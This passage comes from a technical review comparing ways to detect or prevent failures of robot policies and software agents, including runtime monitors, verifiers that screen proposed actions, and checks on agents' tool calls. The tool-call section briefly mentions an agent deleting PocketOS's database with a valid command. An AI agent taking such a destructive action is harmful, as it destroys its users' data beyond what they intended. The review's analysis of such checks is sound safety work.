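4. FAIL-Detect raises an alarm if the score exceeds a changing conformal threshold, with α set to 0.05.

Xu and colleagues tried this score and several alternatives in the same framework. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. It was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures come from whichever score did best in each setting. A user would have to choose one score in advance and might get lower accuracy.

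The noise-based score was the most consistent and is fast enough to use during execution. In the nut task, it took 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it sampled 256 action chunks each time.

In the examples that Xu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm coincides with the visible failure. The score jumps when a nut slips out of the gripper, or when two arms drop a hammer while passing it between them, so the alarm comes too late to prevent the drop.

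Unfamiliar situations also don't always lead to failure. In PREFAIL's tests, FAIL-Detect flagged essentially every fast-moving episode. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave a cleaning robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones, and when they crumpled a towel that another robot had to fold. Most of the scores they tried did worse in these new conditions when thresholds were calibrated under the usual ones, and some flagged nearly every successful episode. Recalibrating helped, but it required first collecting successful episodes from the new setting.

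### Requiring two signals to agree

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which tries to distinguish harmless unfamiliar situations from those that lead to failure. FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

To measure novelty, FIPER compares the outputs of two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful episodes. It does this less accurately on unfamiliar observations, so a larger difference between the outputs indicates greater novelty.

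To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of possible action chunks and computes their entropy, which is high when the samples are scattered. Variance would be a worse measure because a robot that could equally well pick up the object on the left or the one on the right produces two tight groups of actions that are far apart. These have high variance but fairly low entropy, and either choice may succeed. FIPER sums each signal over a short window so that one odd moment does not trigger an alarm.

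Römer and colleagues tested different ways of combining the signals and setting the threshold. The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Alarm time is a fraction of the episode's time limit and covers only the failures that FIPER caught.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Set separately at each timestep | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
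| Both signals | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Either signal | Set separately at each timestep | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either signal | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |

Requiring both signals greatly reduces false alarms. But FIPER's main results come from the first row, which uses a threshold without the conformal guarantee and flags more than a third of successful episodes. The conformal band flags 16%, but it raises alarms later and misses more failures. That rate is still above the target rates of 1–10%, probably because the test includes altered scenes that the calibration episodes did not cover.

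The last two rows also show that a very early alarm time can mean little, while scoring on accuracy alone would favour a monitor that waited until the end. Römer and colleagues therefore propose a measure that gives less credit for detecting a failure the later the alarm comes.

They also found that summing scores over the whole episode, as STAC does, delays alarms considerably. Failed episodes in their tests often lasted longer, so the sum partly measures duration.

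*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when either of two signals is high. One measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in its training data. The other measures disagreement between the unused end of the last action chunk and the start of the new one, which requires no extra samples. With the policy π0.5, disagreement between chunks worked better in a task with blocks, while internal features worked better in a task with a drawer.

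Both signals can miss a policy that fails with high confidence, for example by stopping before it has finished or not following its instruction. This gap could be serious because going for the wrong target can be a common failure, as Shen and colleagues found with Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

### Predicting the next risk

A stronger monitor appeared in October 2026. ReAP, from Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, scores both the current scene and what the policy is about to do. It has two parts:

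- A *detector* condenses the camera images into a short vector and estimates the current risk of failure. It learns from episodes labelled only as success or failure.
- A *predictor* takes that vector and the proposed actions, and estimates what the vector will be after the robot has carried them out. The detector's final layer then converts the predicted vector into a future risk.

ReAP raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own conformal threshold, so it can warn of a bad action while the scene still looks normal.

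Liu, Qing and colleagues compared ReAP with the earlier monitors on the same ten LIBERO tasks, using two policies. They also report alarm time as a fraction of the episode, but they count a missed failure as 1, so their alarm times aren't comparable with FIPER's own.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Alarm time, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Alarm time, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 77.0% | 0.33 | 86.5% | 0.40 |
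| SAFE | 68.7% | 0.64 | 86.9% | 0.38 |
| FIPER | 80.8% | 0.81 | 86.6% | 0.52 |
| FAIL-Detect's noise-based score | 53.1% | 0.81 | 86.2% | 0.45 |

With OpenVLA, ReAP's average alarm came about twice as early as SAFE's. FIPER was slightly more accurate than ReAP but raised alarms much later. With π0, ReAP had no clear advantage over SAFE. Both parts of ReAP contributed to the OpenVLA result. The alarm time was 0.45 with the detector alone and 0.41 with the predictor alone.

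None of these alarm times shows whether the failure was still avoidable. If a robot drops an object a quarter of the way through an episode, an alarm a third of the way through counts as early, even though it is too late to prevent the drop. PREFAIL's tests are more informative because they gave no credit for alarms after t_stop.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Monitors also have to cope with changes in the robot's surroundings. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real robot with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They measured its performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over a wide range of thresholds.

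With π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41, while a monitor that flagged every episode would have scored 0.73. F1 favours constant alarms when most episodes fail, as they did here, but SAFE's result is still poor. Rajaprakash and colleagues then added episodes with deliberately altered scenes and instructions to both training and calibration. This raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST.

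A robot in regular use should fail much less often than one in such a test, which creates another problem. Suppose that 2% of episodes fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes. In 1,000 episodes:

- 20 episodes fail, and the monitor catches 18 of them.
- 980 episodes succeed, and the monitor flags 49 of them.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct because failures are rare. If half of the episodes failed, as in many benchmarks, the same monitor would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. A monitor with the rates in the first row of FIPER's table would raise about 18 correct alarms and 343 false ones if 2% of episodes failed.

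When 2% of episodes fail, a monitor that catches 90% of failures must flag no more than about 1.8% of successes for at least half of its alarms to be correct. The simple conformal method needs at least 54 successful calibration episodes to guarantee that false alarm rate, and the higher alarm threshold will usually miss more failures.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the alarms trigger. If an alarm only makes the robot slow down, as in PREFAIL, 49 false alarms delay the robot slightly. If each alarm stops the robot and calls a person, staff may start to ignore all of them, including the 18 correct ones.

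### Whether monitors are reactive

Researchers disagree about whether runtime monitors should be grouped with post-hoc diagnosis. Pappa and colleagues call SAFE reactive and say that other runtime monitors mainly detect anomalies after they occur. Shangguan and colleagues discuss FAIL-Detect under proactive prediction, though they criticize its performance.

The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular alarm than for a whole class of methods. An alarm can prevent a failure if it comes early enough before that failure's t_stop to leave time to react, and if the robot or a person has a response that would help.

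FAIL-Detect raises its alarm as the nut slips, so the alarm does not meet the first condition for the slip, and "reactive" is a fair description. It may still meet that condition for the task if the robot has time to pick up the nut. Similarly, SAFE's alarm after a policy freezes is too late to prevent the freeze, but a person could take over and finish the job if nothing has fallen or broken. PREFAIL's alarms usually meet both conditions for a fall.

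SAFE's alarms after the first timestep are early enough, but how the robot should respond is less clear. *VLA-Scope* (2026) distinguishes monitors that predict whether the whole episode will fail, such as SAFE, from those that identify the steps just before a recorded failure. SAFE's alarm may be correct without indicating what will go wrong or when, so it doesn't identify which movement to change. The robot can stop or ask for help, and stopping may prevent damage but leaves the task unfinished.

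The main tests of SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER also measure alarms but not what a response would achieve. For example, Gu and colleagues compared SAFE's alarms with people's judgements using episodes in which nobody had intervened. Early alarms in such tests are opportunities to prevent failures, but some may be impossible to use.

ReAP's predictor is a borderline case because it evaluates proposed actions before the robot carries them out. But it only raises an alarm, and something else has to decide what happens next. Pappa and colleagues' own system, DILLO, responds to an action chunk it rates as bad by searching the policy's other proposals for a better one.

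## Checking an action before it is carried out

A pre-execution check evaluates a proposed action before it is carried out. The evidence is a prediction or a rule that the action would break, so the check can finish before t_stop as long as waiting does no harm. A robot about to reach for a cup can usually pause for a few seconds, but one already carrying a box at full speed cannot.

Most checks for robots use the same loop:

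1. The policy proposes several action chunks for the current scene.
2. A second model predicts what each chunk would do.
3. A verifier compares the predictions with the task and rejects the bad chunks or ranks them lower.
4. The robot executes one of the chunks, and the loop starts again.

The loop leaves the policy unchanged. It works because many policies choose their actions partly at random, so they can propose different movements for the same scene. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) calls the simplest version best-of-N selection, in which the policy proposes N chunks, the verifier scores each one, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a world model generates images of each chunk's predicted result, and another model scores the chunks by how much task progress the images show.

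### Describing predicted outcomes

A policy may propose a good action and still choose a bad one. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up cups both by the handle and by the rim may put its fingers inside a cup of water meant for a guest. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, designed a system called FOREWARN for such cases:

1. The policy proposes 100 plans, and an algorithm groups them into six typical ones.
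2. For each of the six, a world model predicts the next 64 time steps, about 4.3 seconds of motion. The prediction is a series of compact vectors, not images.
3. A VLM with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read these vectors, describes each outcome in words, including details such as which part of the cup the robot grasps.
4. The same VLM compares the six descriptions with the task and picks a plan.

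The researchers tested FOREWARN on a real robot arm. They also changed the instructions so that a different plan was correct. In one case, they said the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grasp the rim.

| Task | Policy alone, original instructions | FOREWARN, original instructions | Policy alone, new instructions | FOREWARN, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 30% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
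| Pick up a bag of chips | 20% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Put a fork in a bowl | 10% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each figure, but their margins of error match ten trials. The gains of 50 to 60 points under the original instructions are convincing with either number. With ten trials, each gain under the new instructions would be only three more successes.

The written descriptions matter most when the instructions change. A simple classifier, trained to label the world model's predictions as success or failure, matched FOREWARN under the original instructions. Under new instructions it succeeded in only 0%, 10% and 20% of trials, because it had learned a fixed criterion for success.

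FOREWARN's accuracy also depends on its world model. A VLM that received the planned movements as text, without a prediction of their effects, described the outcome correctly in 37% of cases, compared with 82% for FOREWARN. Most of FOREWARN's remaining errors came from inaccurate predictions by the world model.

Each decision takes about 3.7 seconds. The world model accounts for only 0.1 seconds of this, while the VLM takes 1.3 seconds to describe the outcomes and 2.3 seconds to choose. Pappa and colleagues cite the total as evidence that simulating the visual world is too slow for real-time control, but nearly all of the delay comes from the VLM.

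### DILLO's teacher and student

Pappa and colleagues propose an alternative, DILLO, in which a language model reads the policy's internal state and a proposed action chunk, then writes a short description of what the chunk will do and a verdict on it. DILLO uses neither a world model nor images.

DILLO learns this from a *teacher*, a VLM that performs post-hoc diagnosis on recordings of earlier episodes, one chunk (about a second of motion) at a time. For each chunk, the teacher receives the images recorded during it, the exact positions of the gripper and objects from the simulator, and whether the task succeeded. It describes what happened and labels the chunk positive if the robot advanced the task, or negative if the robot stalled, moved erratically or headed towards failure.

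The recordings need to contain many kinds of failure. They came from versions of the policy that succeeded about 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, with noise added to some observations so that even a competent policy would drift off course.

The *student* is DILLO itself, a language model with 1 or 4 billion parameters. Its input is

[task description] ⊕ P_z(z) ⊕ P_a(a)

Here z is the vector in which the policy summarises the current scene, a is the action chunk, and ⊕ means joining the parts into one sequence. P_z and P_a are small converters that turn the two into a form the language model can process like words. Training has three stages:

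1. *Alignment.* Only the two converters train, while the language model stays fixed.
2. *Description.* The converters and a small set of added weights in the language model train together to reproduce the teacher's descriptions.
3. *Verdict.* The student also learns to give the teacher's verdict after its description. Training minimises L_description + λ · L_verdict, where each L measures the error on one part and λ sets the weight of the verdict.

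During an episode, the policy proposes five chunks, DILLO judges all five at once, and the robot executes one with a positive verdict. If none gets a positive verdict, the policy can propose more, up to a set number of rounds. If DILLO rejects those too, the robot executes one of the rejected chunks anyway to avoid stalling, so DILLO cannot veto an action.

DILLO takes 0.26 seconds per decision with its smaller model and 0.38 seconds with its larger one, on a less powerful graphics card than FOREWARN's. On LIBERO-10, episodes steered by the smaller model averaged 13 decisions, so DILLO added about three seconds per episode. The same decisions would take 48 seconds at FOREWARN's speed, although FOREWARN judges longer stretches of motion and might need fewer decisions.

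DILLO rests on what Pappa and colleagues call the latent sufficiency hypothesis:

I(o; y) ≈ I((z, a); y)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another, *o* is the full recording of what happens, and *y* is the outcome. The hypothesis is that the policy's internal state and planned actions contain about as much information about the outcome as the full recording does.

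The DILLO paper's measurements support a weaker claim. The measure was how often a description gave the right direction of movement for the gripper and objects. On seven of eight sets of tasks, the 4-billion-parameter DILLO beat a model of the same size given the current image and a few examples. But a model that also received the image from after the action beat DILLO on seven of the eight, without any fine-tuning, so the recording evidently contains information that DILLO lacks. DILLO also depends on the policy's own view of the scene, so the check may miss an obstacle that the policy fails to detect.

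### DILLO's results

Pappa and colleagues tested DILLO in simulation on three tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark (the first three rows of the table) and five LIBERO suites, with 20 episodes per task. Verdict accuracy is the share of chunks on which DILLO's verdict matched the reference label.

| Task or suite | Success, policy alone | Success, DILLO 1B | Success, DILLO 4B | Verdict accuracy, DILLO 4B |
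|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 65.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Sweep-Into | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 92.1% |
| Drawer-Open | 75.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | 82.0% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.0% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 86.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 64.0% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 92.5% |
| LIBERO-90 | 71.4% | 68.6% | 70.5% | 85.7% |

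The largest gains rest on few episodes. On Soccer, the success rate rose from 65% to 80%, but that is a change from 13 to 16 successes out of 20, which could easily be chance. The LIBERO results are stronger evidence because each suite except LIBERO-90 has ten tasks and therefore 200 episodes. Across those four suites, the larger model raised successes from 604 to 648 out of 800, which is unlikely to be chance.

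The paper's headline figures are more favourable than its full table. It reports an average gain of 9.3 percentage points, which matches the average from taking the better of the two model sizes for each task and leaving out LIBERO-90. A user has to choose one model in advance, and over all eight rows the larger model gained 7.0 points on average and the smaller one 4.0. The reported verdict accuracy of 91.4% is the larger model's average on the three MetaWorld tasks. Its average on the five LIBERO suites is 86.7%.

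Verdict accuracy also measures agreement with uncertain labels. In a separate study of 60 LIBERO episodes, human raters agreed with the reference labels only 69.5% of the time, and DILLO 72.1%.

On LIBERO-90, steering made the policy slightly worse. When the researchers varied how readily DILLO rejected chunks over 900 episodes, moderate rejection improved success by 1.7% and heavier rejection reduced it by 4.4%. On the tasks where the policy alone succeeded less than 70% of the time, moderate rejection improved success by 17.5%. A check can prevent fewer failures and disrupt more successes when the policy already usually succeeds.

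Training DILLO to write descriptions seems to improve its verdicts. Averaged over the LIBERO suites, the policy alone succeeded in 74.7% of episodes, and the larger DILLO raised this to 78.9%. A version trained to give only verdicts reached 72.2%, and a small classifier with the same inputs reached 74.2%, both slightly worse than no check. The teacher's post-hoc explanations were therefore useful for training a system that acts before the failure.

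### The arithmetic of screening

How much a check helps depends on the proposals as well as the verifier. Suppose that a share q of proposals is bad, and that the verifier passes bad proposals at rate a and good ones at rate b. The share of bad proposals among those it passes is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

With q = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or 4.5%, because screening has removed most of the bad proposals.

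FOREWARN's measured rates give a less favourable result. In a separate test on the cup and bag tasks, it judged plans one at a time. Under familiar instructions, it passed 76% of good plans and 11% of bad ones. Under new instructions, it passed 73% of good plans and 22% of bad ones. If 30% of the plans were bad (q = 0.3), bad plans would make up 5.8% of those passed under familiar instructions and 11.4% under new ones.

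The next table keeps a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 and assumes five independent proposals per decision. In the last column, if the verifier rejects all five, the robot executes one of them at random, following DILLO's rule.

| Bad proposals | Bad share among those passed | Chance that the verifier rejects all five | Chance that the robot executes a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 19.5% |
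| 90% | 50.0% | 37.1% | 68.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 100% |

If every proposal is bad, screening can't find a good one to run. Proposing more chunks doesn't help, and it can do harm in a system that stops when the verifier rejects everything. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one bad proposal is 41% with five bad proposals and 88% with 20.

Real proposals are also not independent, because the same policy generates them all from the same scene. If 30% of proposals are bad in each scene, screening reduces the chance of executing a bad one to 4.9%. If instead every proposal is bad in 30% of scenes and good in the rest, the overall rate of bad proposals is the same, but the robot still executes a bad one in 30% of scenes, however accurate the verifier is.

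Another sample may avoid a slightly inaccurate grasp, but if the policy has misunderstood which cup to pick up, all five proposals may reach for the wrong one. This limit could matter in practice, since wrong targets were a common cause of failure for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that FOREWARN needs a policy that already contains the right behaviour, and they leave the problem of detecting when no proposal is suitable to future work. A system that could detect this might stop and ask for help instead of choosing the least bad option.

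### Diagnosing a failure that has only been simulated

A diagnoser can also suggest a new plan, which a verifier that only ranks proposals cannot do. The failure it diagnoses then has to happen somewhere harmless. AHA, one of Pappa and colleagues' two examples of post-hoc methods that cannot prevent failures, has done this in a planning system called PRoC3S. Duan and colleagues combined the two as follows:

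1. A language model writes a program that generates plans for the task.
2. PRoC3S tries up to 100 of these plans in a simulator.
3. If they all fail, AHA studies images of the failed attempts and explains what went wrong. The language model uses the explanation to write a new program.
4. If a plan works in the simulator, AHA checks whether it really achieves what the user asked for. If not, the system plans again.

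In PRoC3S, the robot moves only after a plan has passed a check. Without AHA, the check covers a fixed list of problems, such as collisions and positions the arm can't reach. A plan can avoid all of these and still put an object in the wrong place.

The success rate was 36.7 percentage points higher with AHA as the diagnoser than with GPT-4o, a difference of 11 trials out of 30 (three tasks with ten trials each). This comparison shows that the quality of the diagnosis affects how often such a system succeeds, but not how much better AHA is than no diagnosis.

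*Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a predicted image where PRoC3S uses a simulator. Its system, ReflectVLM, plans how to assemble interlocking pieces on a board. Many pieces fit only in a certain order, so a move that looks sensible can block a later one.

At each step, a VLM proposes an action such as "pick up purple". A *diffusion model*, a type of image generator, then predicts how the board will look after that action. The VLM proposes the next action from the predicted image, and the two models repeat this for several actions. The VLM then receives the plan and the last predicted image, and either keeps or changes the first action. In one run, the VLM planned to pick up a purple brick, but the predicted image showed little progress, so it switched to the yellow brick.

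Feng and colleagues trained the VLM for this on recordings of its earlier attempts. They showed it an image of what had actually happened a few steps later and taught it to answer with the action an expert program would have chosen. The table shows results on 100 new simulated tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection in training or use | 77.8% | – |
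| Reflection in training only | 82.2% | 0.45 s |
| Reflection in both, with predicted images | 82.4% | 11.1 s |
| Reflection in both, with the simulator's true outcomes | 85.4% | 6.05 s |

Most of the benefit came from training. Once the VLM had learned from recorded outcomes, predicting outcomes before each action added only 0.2 points and took about 25 times as long. Using the true outcomes instead added 3.2 points, which suggests that inaccurate predictions are part of the problem, as they were for FOREWARN. Even the 0.2-point gain may be overstated, because the diffusion model's training data included a few test examples.

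A check can also replace good plans with bad ones. When Feng and colleagues added a standard search method to an earlier version of the VLM, the success rate fell from 47.8% to 24.0%. The search solved some difficult tasks but sometimes overrode plans that would have worked.

### Checks on tool calls

Software agents are easier to stop than robots because each tool call is a separate request that a program can hold back. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a check can examine before a call runs: whether the agent has permission to use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, and whether sensitive values come from a trusted source.

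The simplest checks test only whether the call is valid. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It checks that the program exists, the syntax is correct and the program accepts the options given. It needs no language model and typically takes 2.55 milliseconds.

On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the check caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. In the terms used above, a = 0.042 and b = 0.9. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, only about 0.2% of the commands that passed would be invalid, but about two thirds of the flagged commands would be valid. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking only commands that fail the syntax and existence tests, which caught half of the errors with no false alarms, and warning about doubtful options.

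The strongest reason to check an action beforehand is that some errors produce no error message, so nothing prompts a diagnosis afterwards. Althoubi tested edits to code files in which the agent gives the line numbers to replace. If the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, 99.1% of these edits changed the wrong lines without any warning. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently changed the wrong lines when the system refused ambiguous matches, because they failed visibly if the text was not where the agent expected it.

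A validity check can pass an unwise action. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent a command that worked as Railway had designed it to, so a validity check would probably have allowed it.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checks whether an action follows a company's rules. The paper tests this on customer service agents that book and change flights. Before an agent calls a tool that changes a booking or issues a voucher, a second language model reads the company's rules, a checklist for that tool and the whole conversation. It either allows the call, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation.

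The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts. ToolGuard, an earlier check, uses only the details of the call, not the conversation.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains for the three agents were six, three and six tasks. These gains are statistically clear when Kang and colleagues pool the agents, but several of the results for individual agents could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the 24 requests that the agents should have refused, which all three handled correctly in every attempt with PolicyGuard.

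ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse by blocking legitimate changes. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded every time on 13 without ToolGuard and on five with it. The details of a tool call don't show whether the customer agreed to it, and 29 of the 43 airline rules depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, it allowed no legitimate changes in 104 runs.

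Using a separate verifier also worked better than asking the agent to check itself. GPT 5.4 completed 58% of the tasks when a second copy of the model reviewed its calls, and 50% when it reviewed them itself with the same rules and checklist.

The benefit was much smaller in other settings. PolicyGuard helped GPT 5.4 complete one more of the 114 retail tasks and one more of the 114 telecom tasks. It checks only calls that change something, so an agent can still promise a customer a refund that the rules forbid.

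Unlike DILLO, the tool-call check in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can refuse every proposal. It can pass a call, block it or give the agent feedback for another try. If the agent runs out of tries, the system blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and sends them the full history of the interaction and the feedback. This leaves the task unfinished for the moment.

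## Intervening before and after the failure, compared on the same tasks

Most of the studies described so far compare one method with an unassisted policy. Their robots, tasks and failures differ, so they can't show whether it is better to intervene before or after a failure. A few experiments test both on the same tasks.

### An open drawer in the way

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) make the closest comparison in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, the source of the drawer-closing program mentioned earlier. They had the VLA π0.5 perform two skills in a row in a simulated LIBERO kitchen. In one pair, the robot opens the middle drawer and then pushes a plate to the front of the stove. It did each reliably alone, but in all ten trials it failed to push the plate after opening the drawer, because its arm ran into the drawer.

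The researchers tested 64 such pairs ten times each, for 640 transitions. The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time alone, but only 14.2% of the time when they started where the previous skill had ended. Returning the arm to its home position before the next skill started raised the success rate from 14.2% to 82.8%.

To explain the remaining failures, the researchers replayed the same transitions and changed one thing at a time. Hiding the leftover objects from the camera without moving them raised success by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Putting the objects back where they belonged raised success by 10 points, to 92.8%, and cut collisions from 17.8% of transitions to 2.0%. The policy therefore fails mainly because it repeats its usual movement even when something is in the way.

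A movement that repeats is also easy to predict. The researchers use this to check for collisions before a skill starts:

1. They run the skill alone and keep the successful runs, between 37 and 89 per skill.
2. They divide the space around the robot into 1 cm cubes and work out which cubes the arm, the gripper and any held object pass through in each run.
3. For each cube *x*, they calculate E(x), the share of the runs that pass through it. These values form the *Skill Envelope*.
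4. Before the skill starts in a new scene, the check finds everything that earlier skills have moved or opened, and looks up the highest E(x) in the space that each item now occupies.
5. If that value is at least 0.05, the check reports the item as blocking the skill.

With 37 recorded runs, an item counts as blocking if at least two runs passed through its position. The method needs no examples of failure and only one envelope per skill, so ten skills need ten envelopes rather than tests of all 90 ordered pairs.

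Whether an object is in the way depends on the skill. The open middle drawer badly affected five of the nine skills that could come next, but the robot still turned on the stove every time because its arm passed clear of the drawer.

If a drawer is in the way, a short program closes it before the policy starts. Closing the drawer can undo an earlier step, so the full procedure repeats any undone step at the end.

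### Repair before and after contact

Zhang, Xiang and Chen compared this with a version that closes the drawer only after the arm has hit something. The table shows how often the second skill succeeded.

| Response | All 640 transitions | Middle drawer open (90) | Top drawer open (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the arm home only | 82.8% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Repair after contact | 91.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
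| Repair before contact | 92.3% | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| Perfect reset by the simulator | 92.8% | 93.3% | 92.0% |

Over all 640 transitions, the two kinds of repair differ by six successes, less than a percentage point. This average understates the difference on transitions with an open drawer, because 500 of the 640 have none and the repair programs can only close drawers. In those 500, the robot already succeeded 92.0% of the time once its arm had returned home. The before-contact repair ran only on the other 140.

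When a drawer was open, repair before contact succeeded in 133 of 140 cases and repair after contact in 116 of 140, a gap of 12 percentage points. One likely reason is that a collision disturbs the scene, as failed attempts did in LIBERO-Recover.

However, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The two drawer columns come from 140 new transitions that are separate from those in the first column. If the two repairs did equally well when no drawer was open, the six-transition gap in the first column implies an advantage of only about four points among the original open-drawer cases.

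Repairing the scene before contact also prevents the arm from hitting the drawer, a benefit that success rates don't capture. If the robot repairs the scene after the collision, the episode still counts as a success as long as the robot finishes the task. On a real robot, that collision could damage the drawer or the arm.

In the original set, the check flagged all 70 open-drawer cases that would have failed. It also flagged about 50 of the 70 that would have succeeded, so the robot closed those drawers unnecessarily. Closing every open drawer without checking gave the same success rate and took only 20 more repairs, so the check would matter more if repairs were slow or risky.

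The envelopes also predicted the next skill's success more accurately than VLMs did. On 429 transitions, a score based on the envelopes had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.793 for the best VLM, Qwen4-Max. The VLMs tended to treat an open drawer as an obstacle to nearly everything, including turning on the stove. The comparison favours the envelopes somewhat, because the researchers fitted the envelope score to the outcomes of other transitions, while the VLMs had only a prompt. It also leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest critics in Du and colleagues' tests.

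Predicting collisions from a single depth camera worked almost as well as using the simulator's exact positions (0.944 against 0.946) and typically took 0.43 seconds. Predictions were less accurate for loose objects than for drawers.

All these results come from one policy in one simulated kitchen, and the system cannot yet move a loose object out of the way. The researchers plan to test it with other policies, in more cluttered scenes and on a real robot.

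*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) describes a purely reactive system for the same kind of drawer problem, which detects the trouble, restores the drawer and resumes the task. The system completed 3.5 times as many full sequences as the policy alone, but only 51% as many as a version with perfect information from the simulator. The evidence is thin, with a sample of ten and a p-value of 0.047. On a real robot, the system's external camera could not show failed grasps, so a reactive system can miss a failure even after it has happened.

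### Comparing the scene before each step

A check can also look for problems other than collisions. Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, compare the scene before each subtask with scenes from which the same subtask has succeeded. Like REFLECT, their system turns each scene into a graph of objects and relations. It then averages three measures of similarity between the current graph and a stored one:

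S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc) / 3

S_node measures how well the objects and their states match between the two graphs, S_edge is the fraction of relations the graphs share, and S_struc measures whether each object has a similar number of relations in both.

Suppose the robot is about to put a mug in a coffee machine that already holds a cup. The stored graph has two objects and one relation, "mug near machine". The current graph adds the cup and the relation "cup in machine". If the mug and machine match perfectly, S_node is 2/3 because two of the three objects match, and S_edge is 1/2. S_struc is 0.75 if differences are divided by two, the largest number of relations that any object has here. The average is 0.64, below the threshold of 0.85 used in the experiments. (The numbers are an illustration.)

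When the score is low, GPT-4o judges whether the scene is suitable anyway. If it is, the system stores the scene as a new reference and continues. If not, GPT-4o explains the problem and writes a new plan.

Yu and colleagues tested this on the 100 simulated failures in RoboFail and on 150 new ones. They divided RoboFail into 68 failures that a robot could detect beforehand, such as starting a microwave with its door open, and 32 that it could detect only afterwards, such as a dropped object. The table compares their system with two versions of REFLECT and with two VLMs that check before each subtask.

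| Method | Detectable beforehand (68) | Visible only afterwards (32) | New failures (150) | Average time, new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT, after the whole task | 66.2% | 56.3% | 58.7% | 195 s |
| REFLECT, after each subtask | 69.1% | 65.1% | 66.7% | 169 s |
| GPT-4o, before each subtask | 48.5% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 210 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before each subtask | 44.1% | 46.9% | 46.0% | 205 s |
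| Scene-graph check, before each subtask | 73.5% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 143 s |

The scene-graph check did best. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also checked the scene before acting, but they did worse than REFLECT, which intervened only after the failure. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but a poor check before a failure can still help less than a good diagnosis afterward.

On the 68 failures that a robot could detect beforehand, the scene-graph check beat the faster version of REFLECT by only three cases. Its 18-case lead on the new failures is more convincing, although the researchers designed that set to test early detection. They also removed the sound from RoboFail, which puts REFLECT at a disadvantage. Every test case contained a failure, so the results don't show how often the check would disrupt a task that was going well.

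Some failures are hard to reverse. In one run, the robot had to put sliced lettuce in a bowl, but the bowl was full of wine. The scene-graph check led it to deal with the bowl first, while both versions of REFLECT changed the plan only after the lettuce was in the wine.

The check still depends on diagnosis. Removing the step that explains the mismatch cut success from 75.7% to 37.7%. The robot could still detect the mismatch, but had no explanation to guide its new plan.

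### Failures that a plan check cannot foresee

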